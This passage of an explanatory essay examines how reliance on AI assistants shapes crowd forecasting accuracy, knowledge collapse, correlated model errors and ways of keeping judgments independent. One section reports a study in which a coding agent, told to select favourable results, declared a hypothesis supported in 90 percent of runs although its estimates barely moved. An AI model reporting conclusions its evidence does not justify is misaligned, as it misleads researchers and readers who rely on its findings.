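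Spiro also found no significant change in the variance of the crowd's forecasts from one question to another. This variance doesn't measure disagreement among people answering the same question, so it doesn't show whether predictive diversity fell.

Another study in the same paper compared the crowd's pattern of errors across five topics with the models' pattern. If people were absorbing the models' biases, the two should have become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but their correlation fell from 0.87 to −0.28. The change wasn't statistically significant, and some of the later averages came from fewer than ten questions.

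The earlier figures are more useful for showing what following the models could have done. The table gives the forecasts' average bias in percentage points. Positive numbers mean forecasters overestimated how likely events were. The fourth column applies the formula with a weight of 0.3.

| Topic | Models' bias | Crowd's bias before ChatGPT | Crowd's bias if it had moved 30 percent toward the models | Crowd's actual bias after ChatGPT |
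|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | +7.0 | −6.5 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +16.8 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +14.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

On technology questions, the models and the crowd had almost the same bias, so no amount of reliance on the models would have changed the crowd's bias much. On economics questions, the crowd was nearly unbiased, and relying on the models would have made it more biased. The two biases had opposite signs only on health questions, but the models' bias was so much larger that giving their answers a weight of 0.3 would have pushed the crowd's bias past zero.

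Spiro warns that models that have learned people's biases could reinforce them. If so, people and an assistant will often err in the same direction, and advice will seldom help as much as it helped the crowd that started 15 units too low. The lung cancer experiment is evidence against this, perhaps because its AI had learned from confirmed diagnoses rather than from what people had written.

### When people hand over the whole analysis

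People increasingly ask AI agents to carry out an entire study instead of advising on an estimate. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested whether this makes research more uniform. They reused a task from an earlier project, in which 73 research teams had analyzed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each on this task and compared them with 20 of the human teams.

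The study measured the diversity of methods and results but not crowd error, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on these attitudes. The agents also worked alone, so the study doesn't show how researchers would use the agents' findings.

Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18, compared with about 16 per human team. Alizadeh and colleagues compared pairs of these models on 174 choices, such as which countries to include. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the typical pair scored about 0.45 among the human teams and within Claude Code's runs, but 0.70 within Codex's. The two agents' models were more similar to each other than either agent's were to the human teams'.

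Predictive diversity depends on the estimates, however, and varied methods don't necessarily produce varied estimates. About 77 percent of Claude Code's results were statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 59 percent of the human teams', and 4 percent were significantly positive, compared with 19 percent of the teams'. Both agents had the same average estimate, a tiny negative effect of 0.008 standard deviations. This could mean that both found the right answer or that they shared a bias.

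Some of the agents' choices were more uniform than people's. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the agents rarely included Eastern Europe. If leaving out Eastern European countries distorts the result, running the agent more times won't correct it.

The agents' written conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 90 percent of runs, up from 10 percent, although its estimates hardly changed. The same instruction raised Codex's share only from 15 to 25 percent. If 20 researchers all gave Claude Code this instruction, a reader who counted their conclusions would see near-unanimous support that the estimates don't justify. Researchers who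 favor opposing hypotheses might each get a conclusion that supports theirs, even from similar estimates.

Two more studies found that AI analysts disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on three datasets often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, and changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results systematically. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that written reviews by other AIs barely changed the spread of estimates. A few choices of method produced most of that spread, and for some hypotheses a single choice produced nearly all of it.

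Averaging many runs won't correct an agent that usually picks the wrong method. If one method gives an estimate of 2 and another gives 6, and the agent picks the first in 80 percent of its runs, the average over thousands of runs will be close to 2.8, even if the correct answer is 6.

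## What reliance does to people's own knowledge over time

The calculations so far assume that what people know before they ask an assistant doesn't change. But people who can get a good forecast in seconds have less reason to follow prices, read reports or work anything out for themselves. If many of them stop, the crowd loses information that averaging can't restore. The assistants may later lose it too, because they learn partly from what people write.

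When people stop gathering their own information, the immediate effect on a crowd is the same as if they gave the assistant's advice more weight. In the earlier example, inflation is 3 percent and people move halfway toward an assistant's prediction of 4 percent. A crowd that would have averaged 3.1 percent alone then has a crowd error of about 0.30. If half its members stop following prices and repeat the assistant's figure, that error doubles to about 0.60. The same change would help the crowd that would have predicted 5 percent alone, cutting its error from 2.25 to about 1.56. Over time, the assistant's own error may also grow as fewer people produce the information its answers draw on.

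### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Each person in their model lives for one period and must predict two things. One is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works. The other is specific to that person's situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Getting the second right is useless without the first, since a perfect list of symptoms doesn't help a doctor who misunderstands the disease.

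In the model, each person chooses how much effort to put into learning. Through that effort they learn about their own situation and also produce a little general knowledge, which their community pools and passes on to the next generation. One person's contribution is too small to affect their own results, so people choose their effort only for its private benefit. An AI then advises everyone about their own situation but, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge.

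General knowledge also goes out of date, because the world changes. The expected squared error of the community's general prediction therefore follows the rule

next error = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ current error + new information from effort) + change in the world

Everyone in a community makes the same general prediction, so the expected error of that prediction is also the crowd's expected error. Suppose the error is 1, effort supplies 1 unit of information per period, and change in the world adds 0.5 to the error. The next error is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) + 0.5 = 1, so the error stays the same. If AI advice leads people to halve their effort, the error rises to 1.17 in the next period and eventually settles at 1.28. If people stop making an effort, the error grows by 0.5 every period without limit. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome *knowledge collapse*.

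People's effort to learn can dwindle to nothing because general knowledge makes that effort worthwhile. When a community has less general knowledge, its members put less effort into learning, which leaves the community with even less. Whether this spiral continues depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. Collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent smaller reward reduces effort by about a third.

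When knowledge is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain the stock of knowledge falls with the square of the stock, and the effort people choose falls with the stock raised to half the elasticity. The threshold is 4 because the two exponents are equal there. At an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the effort people choose to an eighth but the effort needed only to a quarter, so the remaining knowledge is gradually lost. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock cuts the effort people choose only to half, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers.

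When the elasticity is above 4, the result also depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy threshold, communities that start with enough general knowledge keep it, and the others lose all of it. The more accurate the AI is, the more knowledge a community needs at the start to keep it. Above that threshold, every community loses all its general knowledge. When the elasticity is below 4, this total loss doesn't happen, but a more accurate AI still leaves less general knowledge in the long run.

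Acemoglu and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to pool knowledge among more people. This always helps, but with steeply diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in the size of the pool raises the dangerous level of AI accuracy by roughly the same amount. The second is for a regulator to make the AI's advice deliberately less accurate. If knowledge has already run low, the regulator could first withhold the advice completely for a while. According to the model's formula for very large communities at risk of collapse, the best level of accuracy is still more than 80 percent of the level at which collapse becomes certain.

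Nobody knows whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it, and that it probably differs between fields. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who all make the same choice. Real generations overlap, and some people enjoy learning and would presumably keep doing it whatever advice was available.

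Total collapse is also impossible if some general knowledge arrives regardless of people's effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show this for data that AI generates, which they consider most useful where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics. A statistical office that keeps collecting prices would have the same effect in their equations. In the example above, an office that supplied half a unit of information per period would hold the error at 1.28 even if everyone else stopped learning, so for inflation a lasting loss of accuracy is a more realistic concern than collapse.

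### Narrower knowledge and double counting

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a different kind of loss. People can pay full price for a random sample from the full range of knowledge, or pay less for an AI's sample, which comes only from the middle of that range. They earn more by bringing public knowledge closer to the truth, so unusual knowledge becomes more rewarding when it is scarce. After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.09 with no discount on the AI's samples, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount.

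This result depends on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40 percent of all knowledge. When Peterson let it cover everything within two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. The narrowing gets steadily worse only if each new generation mistakes what the public currently knows for everything there is to know.

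Peterson's AI cuts off both ends of the range equally, so a crowd that averaged its samples would become less diverse but keep the same average. The average would become less accurate if the missing knowledge were mostly at one end, for example if assistants tended to overlook unusual causes of high inflation.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), people never stop gathering evidence, yet they can still all become confident in the same wrong answer. Each person keeps taking new measurements of some quantity and tells an assistant what they believe. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The assistant then learns from their inflated confidence. The group settles on a false value if

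number of people × assistant's trust in each person × each person's trust in the assistant > 1

Trust of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to lock in a false belief, provided the assistant's trust in each person doesn't shrink as more people join. If the assistant divided a total trust of 1 equally among its users, they would lock in a false belief only if they trusted the assistant more than themselves.

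*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback differently, by varying how often the AI retrains. People start with one private observation each, then learn from their contacts and from an AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs. If the AI retrains too quickly, no weighting of the training data reliably improves on having no AI across the social networks considered. Groups whose members mostly listen to each other repeat their own views, and the AI feeds the repetition back to them. If the AI retrains slowly enough, some weightings reliably help. Unlike the people in Qiu and colleagues' model, these people never receive new evidence after the start.

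Checking the advice can break such loops. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because too few people keep track of a changing world. Adding an AI that learned from the population's average didn't resolve the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves whenever a copied answer failed did. This works better for computer code, where failures show up quickly, than for a forecast that takes a year to check.

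### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Among individual heavy users, diversity appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

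Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence. It concerns the subjects people bring up, not how accurate their beliefs are. It also can't show that the updates changed people's messages by feeding earlier users' opinions back to them, which is the mechanism in the model.

### Do people contribute less?

Most other real-world tests are about whether people contribute less to public knowledge once they can ask an AI, which is an earlier step in the argument. The later steps, in which shared knowledge shrinks, passes a tipping point and makes crowds less accurate, have not been tested outside models and simulations.

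The strongest evidence of a decline comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In a 2024 study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell 25 percent relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most.

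The questions that disappeared were mostly easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to classify 54,600 sampled questions about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics that the site had already covered heavily. The public loses little when nobody posts another version of a familiar question, so a 25 percent drop in activity may mean a much smaller loss of new knowledge. But because these figures are shares, the number of advanced questions also fell if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 percent.

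The people who write answers may also have changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped Stack Overflow users by what they did in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mostly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more, and their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's. Those who had mostly written answers wrote fewer. Some of this shift in asking and answering would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for an unusually one-sided year tend to have a more ordinary one next, but that doesn't explain the growing similarity to GPT-3.5. If people were pasting in its answers, those answers added no independent information to the site.

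Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities, shows no comparable decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 communities that offer practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. The 95 percent confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

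Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release, and often found changes as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18 percent after the release, but they had already been falling at that rate for years. This is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, but it doesn't show that the drop on Stack Overflow continued an older trend, because the 66 tests used only Reddit data.

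The main Reddit result covers a period when few people had adopted ChatGPT. In a later comparison covering 2024 and 2025, posts in the advice communities were up 24 percent relative to the hobby communities. By then, Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to show AI summaries in search results, so Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT. AI-written posts could account for only a small part of the rise, because Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the share of such posts grew only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

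Even a clear drop in public questions wouldn't prove that people are learning less, because, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. That shift would still affect what knowledge is publicly available, but a programmer who asks an assistant ten questions a day may be investigating more than one who used to post a question once a month.

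### Skills without the assistant

The evidence on how well people do without AI is thinner and mixed. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote essays with or without a language model. Most who used the model couldn't quote from their own essays afterward. When they later had to write without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence, because the study was small and short and nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

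In the lung cancer experiments, by contrast, practicing with AI help made trainees better at reading scans without it. The trainees had to make each diagnosis themselves, whereas someone can hand in an AI-written essay without thinking much about the subject. Reliance may therefore weaken skills mainly when the assistant does the whole task. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what years of use would do.

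### New evidence and freed time

People may also use the time they save to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people regularly spend that time on work that adds to public knowledge, the central mechanism of Acemoglu and colleagues' model fails. Workplace studies show that AI helps people finish tasks faster, but not whether they use the time this way. The Stack Overflow data give a small hint that some might, since people who had mostly written answers began to ask a larger share of their questions about new and emerging topics.

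Assistants can also make it easier for people to investigate questions themselves. In Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model, AI replaces effort but never makes an hour of effort more productive. A real assistant can find a price series, explain how a statistical office built it and help someone analyze it. A person who would never have looked at the data without help might then form a view based on evidence, although the crowd gains less if everyone's assistant suggests the same data and analysis.

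Assistants can search for new information instead of relying on old training data, but this helps only if the pages they find contain something new. *RAG Collapse* (2026) warns that a writer might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and build an article around its list. An assistant that later finds the article would be reading a model's opinion under a human byline. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't catch this, because a person wrote the article.

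## Ways to keep judgments independent

Pollsters can record people's opinions before they see an AI assistant's advice. People can consult several assistants instead of one, and companies can build assistants that make different mistakes. Employers or regulators can steer people away from the most popular assistant, or remove weak ones. These measures reduce different parts of the error in collective judgment, but some make individuals less accurate.

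The table compares these methods in an invented example. Over many questions, the unaided crowd's average and each of three assistants have a typical error of 10, which is an error variance of 100. The assistants have 60, 25 and 15 percent of users, the correlation between their errors is 0.77, and everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.8.

| Change | Crowd's error variance if people's errors are unrelated to the assistants' | Crowd's error variance if that correlation is 0.5 |
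|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 75.8 |
| A pollster uses first judgments and gives advice a weight of 0.5 | 46.8 | 71.8 |
| Everyone averages the three assistants, or a third of people use each | 58.2 | 74.2 |
| The correlation between assistants falls to 0.67 | 56.3 | 72.3 |

Cutting the assistants' weight helps most here because the crowd is as accurate as the assistants. If the assistants' typical error were only 5, cutting their weight to 0.5 would raise the figure in the first column from about 18 to about 30. Spreading people among assistants removes only 2 or 3 percent of the error variance, but it would remove about 14 percent in the first column if the correlation between the assistants were 0.2.

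### Judging before seeing advice

Recording people's judgments before they see an assistant's forecast lets a pollster choose how much weight to give the forecast and see how much people disagreed before it brought their answers closer together. Recording first judgments doesn't in itself make a crowd more accurate. If people would have moved halfway toward the forecast, the pollster gets the same number by averaging their first guesses and moving that average halfway toward the forecast.

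In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a way to keep judgments independent in decisions with two options. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ.

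Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, and worked out what the procedure would have decided for every possible pair of people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

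That average combines a large gain and a large loss. When the AI was right, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people, and when the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Both differences come from how the two methods settled disagreements between the first person and the AI.

| Share of disagreements settled correctly | AI was right | AI was wrong |
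|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, which helped only when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend and hadn't seen the AI's answer, but this didn't guarantee independent errors. They often made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because some cases mislead both people and machines.

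Based on the average rates, the procedure was right about 77 percent of the time, roughly as often as the AI alone. So its main advantage over following the AI is that at least one person agrees with every decision, which may matter a great deal in a hospital or a court.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to advised people, because each of them decided alone, while the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. In the lung cancer experiment, a vote of three trainees who all had the AI's help was about 7 points more accurate than one such trainee. Berger and colleagues didn't test votes among advised people, so part of the 4.45 points may come from the extra person.

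The tiebreaker's skill also matters. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, the least skilled third of people did 17 points better with a highly skilled tiebreaker than with AI advice, but 1 point worse with a tiebreaker as unskilled as themselves. An organization with few experts could therefore use them only to settle disagreements.

If errors are independent, people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, the procedure is right with probability

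p² + 2p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where both people are right, and the second covers cases where one is right and the AI agrees. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. The formula gives the procedure an accuracy of just under 70 percent, because two people who were nearly guessing would often outvote a good AI. This was the only dataset in which people who also saw the AI's explanations sometimes beat the procedure.

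The main obstacle to collecting unaided judgments from a large population is timing. A hospital can withhold an AI's reading until a doctor has written down a diagnosis. A pollster who asks about inflation can't do the same for people who discussed it with ChatGPT last week, because their first answer already includes its advice. If most people form their views this way, unaided judgments may no longer exist.

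### Asking several assistants

Suppose inflation turns out to be 3 percent and three assistants predict 2, 4 and 6 percent. If a third of a crowd adopts each prediction, the crowd's average prediction is 4 percent and its squared error is 1. The same is true if everyone consults all three assistants and adopts their average. But the average individual squared error is about 3.7 in the first crowd and 1 in the second.

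This holds for any three predictions, as long as people give the advice the same weight in both crowds. People who consult several assistants do the averaging themselves instead of leaving it to the crowd. The crowd loses diversity, but by the identity given at the start, individual error falls by exactly the same amount. If the assistants are equally accurate, each person's error variance falls by 53 percent when the correlation between assistants is 0.2 and by 15 percent when it is 0.77.

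The crowd also gains if most people would otherwise have used the same assistant, and the gain can be large in a majority vote. In the earlier example of three independent assistants, the crowd is right 80 percent of the time if one assistant dominates and 89.6 percent of the time if everyone follows the majority of the three.

However, people may not give the advice the same weight. In the experiment with panels of AIs described earlier, Tsuchiya and Baba asked 260 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each with help from one, three or five advisers. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. The advisers were simple decision trees, not chatbots, though GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right in exactly 70 percent of cases, and people without advice were right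 in about 64 percent.

Three advisers beat one in the income task (73.7 percent against 70.6) and the dating task (a median of 68 percent against 64), but not clearly in the reoffending task. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement.

When all three advisers on a panel agreed on a wrong answer, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser dissented, they kept it 60 to 75 percent of the time. But dissent also made people less likely to adopt correct advice, so it made them more cautious without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

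That caution is partly justified. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the size of the majority's lead matters. If each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, a 3–2 majority is also right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single adviser, while a 4–1 majority is right about 93 percent of the time. So it is unsurprising that people in the five-adviser groups gained nothing from 3–2 splits.

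People who consult larger panels will see a lot of disagreement. In the earlier example from Sasahara and colleagues, 20 advisers are each right 90 percent of the time. At least two of them disagree with the rest on about 61 percent of questions, but the majority is almost always right. A user who treats every such split as a sign of unreliable advice will reject many good answers. Even with three advisers this accurate, one dissents on 27 percent of questions.

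Sasahara and colleagues also compared how quickly splits and correct majorities become common as a panel grows. If advisers are right at least 80 percent of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80 percent, splits become at least as likely, starting at 14 advisers if each is right 70 percent of the time and at 6 if each is right 60 percent. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so this doesn't mean that large panels become less reliable.

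Some products already display several models' answers to the same prompt side by side. They could also report how often good advisers would split, as Sasahara and colleagues suggest, but they should still show the size of the majority. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8–6.

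### Counting the same evidence twice

These calculations assume that the advisers are independent. When they aren't, people see less disagreement, and agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose three assistants are each right 80 percent of the time. They all give one shared answer on 77 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest, which makes their error correlation 0.77. They will be unanimous on 89 percent of questions, compared with 52 percent if they were always independent. Their unanimous answers will be right only about 82 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent.

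Treating linked sources as separate confirmations is called *correlation neglect*. Someone might be 90 percent sure of an answer, based on evidence the assistants don't have, and then find that all three assistants agree on a different one. If unanimous advice is right 82 percent of the time, they should keep their answer, but they will drop it if they treat the assistants as independent and think the advice is right 98.5 percent of the time. When many people do this, the crowd loses the members who could have corrected the assistants' shared mistake.

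Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, showed experimentally that many people fail to fully correct for overlap between their sources. They scored each participant on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among 47 people who received linked information and 0.05 among 47 who received independent information. Raising the stakes only lowered the median for linked information to 0.65.

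The problem is probably attention more than ability. In a simpler version of the task, Enke and Zimmermann's median participant corrected for the overlap completely. They concluded that most people had the necessary mathematical skill but approached the problem wrongly, and that drawing attention to the correlation changed people's beliefs substantially. This suggests an easy remedy for AI advice. A service that displays several assistants' answers could tell users when two of them run on the same model or cite the same web page. Users would still have to guess at the overlap in training data, which is harder to see.

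The same error can arise with only one assistant if the assistant and the person using it draw on the same news. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems with this overlap. The assistant adds less new information, and the person counts the shared information twice.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models people who double count evidence because they ignore the overlap between an AI's judgment and their own. In the model, such a person may be more accurate if they also trust the AI too little, because giving its advice less weight partly offsets the double counting. A campaign to increase trust in accurate assistants could therefore backfire unless it also explained what the assistants have in common with each other and with their users.

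### Building assistants that make different mistakes

Removing errors that AI assistants share makes a crowd more accurate, even if nobody changes assistant. It also lowers the correlation between the assistants' errors, but that correlation is a poor target by itself because a company can also lower it by making its assistant worse. Suppose three equally popular assistants each have an error variance of 100, with a pairwise correlation of 0.77. If each company adds unrelated random errors with a variance of 30, the correlation falls to about 0.59, but the crowd's error variance rises from about 85 to 95.

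Cohen and colleagues studied how independent models' judgments can be when all the models learn from one dataset, measuring how often every model fails on the same case. Models trained on separate datasets rarely all fail together. If three such models each have a 10 percent chance of failing on a case, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001.

The main positive result concerns *replicable* training methods. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees the data. A method is replicable if repeating the same random choices with a fresh sample of data nearly always gives the same answer on a given case. Whether a model fails on a case therefore depends mostly on the random choices. If the model is usually right, only a minority of those choices can lead to failure, so several models trained with fresh random choices are unlikely to all fail on the same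 case.

For *k* models, the probability that all of them fail on a case is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here *q* is one model's chance of failing on that case, and *ρ* is the chance that a new sample of data changes the answer. The guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. If *q* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.0001, the probability that three models all fail is at most about 0.009 for at least 99 percent of possible datasets.

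Such a small *ρ* requires a huge amount of data, because the theoretical minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ ρ². Reducing *ρ* from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises that minimum by a factor of thousands. Cohen and colleagues think it is more practical to give each model its own share of the data, unless a developer needs replicability for another reason. They cite a result implying that, in some settings, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset have a better guarantee against failing together than one model trained on all of it and used twice. However, each model learns from less data and may be less accurate on its own.

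Only more data can prevent shared mistakes about a group that is missing from the dataset. If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 3,000 people has a 5 percent chance of containing none of its members. Doubling the sample cuts the chance to about 0.25 percent.

These results also concern a goal other than crowd accuracy. A loan applicant who can try three banks needs only one of the banks' models to be right, while a majority vote of the three models needs two. Suppose exactly two of the three models are wrong on 45 percent of questions, none is wrong on the rest, and each is wrong equally often. Then each model is wrong on 30 percent of questions and all three are never wrong together, but their majority is wrong on 45 percent.

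Cohen and colleagues prove their results for models that sort cases into two categories, and leave text-generating models and models built on shared pre-trained components to future work. The more direct evidence that developers can build AI assistants with distinctive errors comes from the forecasting study, in which Grok 4 and a specially fine-tuned model added more to a team than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did. Companies would also need a reason to build such assistants. Customers pay for good answers, and few would pay extra for an assistant whose mistakes offset other people's.

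### Steering people toward different assistants

When assistants are equally accurate, people can be steered towards different ones without anyone expecting to do worse. An employer could buy licences for two such assistants and assign them to staff at random, so that colleagues who compare notes have different advice to compare. If one assistant is better, people who use the other can expect to do worse, even though the crowd may benefit.

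In the earlier example, two assistants have typical errors of 9 and 10 and a correlation of 0.2. Someone who switches from the better assistant to the worse one raises their own expected squared error by 19, from 81 to 100. If they are the first of a million people to switch, the crowd's expected squared error falls by 126 ÷ 1,000,000, which is too little for them to notice.

The switch may still be worthwhile for the population as a whole. If a million people depend on the collective estimate, for example because it helps set interest rates, their benefits add up to 126. The switch is then worthwhile if people care at least 15 percent as much about errors in the collective estimate as about errors in their own. At a correlation of 0.77, the total benefit is only about 23, and they would have to care at least 81 percent as much. The case for steering people to a worse assistant is therefore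 weak when assistants make similar mistakes.

The metawisdom experiments provide real examples of how mixing aids can make individuals less accurate. In each task, some mixture of the best aid and an aid with an error in the opposite direction would have made the crowd's average exactly right. The table is calculated from the random-assignment groups in *Metawisdom of the Crowd* and in Atwell and Twyman's coin task. An individual's typical error is the square root of the average individual error.

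| | Inflation | Candies | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best aid | Fed's text | Comparison | Comparison |
| Aid with the opposite error | Forecast | Equation | Scale |
| Share of people who would have to switch | 13% | 44% | 8% |
| Error removed from the crowd's average | 0.19 points | 17 candies | 23 coins |
| Individual's typical error with the best aid | 1.2 points | 154 candies | 203 coins |
| Individual's typical error with the other aid | 3.9 points | 295 candies | 522 coins |

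In the inflation task, one person in eight would have had to accept more than three times their typical error to move the crowd's average by 0.19 points. A central bank might find that worthwhile, but the people who used the worse forecasts to negotiate their wages probably wouldn't.

Secretly sending some people to a worse assistant would be hard to defend, especially for questions about health or money. Having everyone consult several assistants avoids much of this problem, because people usually get a better answer that way than from one assistant of similar quality. But if one assistant is much better than the others, people do best by relying mainly on it.

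### Removing the weakest assistant

Removing an inaccurate assistant seems safer than steering people toward one, and it usually helps the assistant's users. But Atwell and Twyman warn that removing it can make the crowd less accurate. They base this warning on their candy example, where the errors of the worst aid's users partly offset everyone else's.

The coin task has the same pattern. Among people who got their top choice, those who used the scale aid averaged 548 and the rest averaged well above the true value of 866. If the scale users had switched to the other two aids and guessed like those aids' users, the crowd's average would have risen from 900 to about 956. In the inflation task, by contrast, users of the worst aid, the price chart, erred in the same direction as the crowd. Removing that aid would have cut the crowd error from 1.38 to about 0.2.

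So the effect of removing an aid depends on which way its users err compared with everyone else. That direction will vary for an AI assistant that answers many kinds of questions, so the earlier rule for mixing two advisers is a better guide. It compares the correlation between their errors with the ratio of their typical errors. At a correlation of 0.77, an assistant whose typical error is more than 30 percent larger than the best assistant's can't help, however few people use it. If the correlation is 0.2, an assistant with four times the best assistant's typical error could help if a small share of people used it.

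A regulator deciding whether to remove an assistant to make collective judgment more accurate would need to compare its answers with other assistants' answers to the same questions. Accuracy scores alone would identify the assistant that serves its own users worst, which is a good reason to warn those users, but the scores wouldn't show whether the population's average judgment would be more accurate without it.
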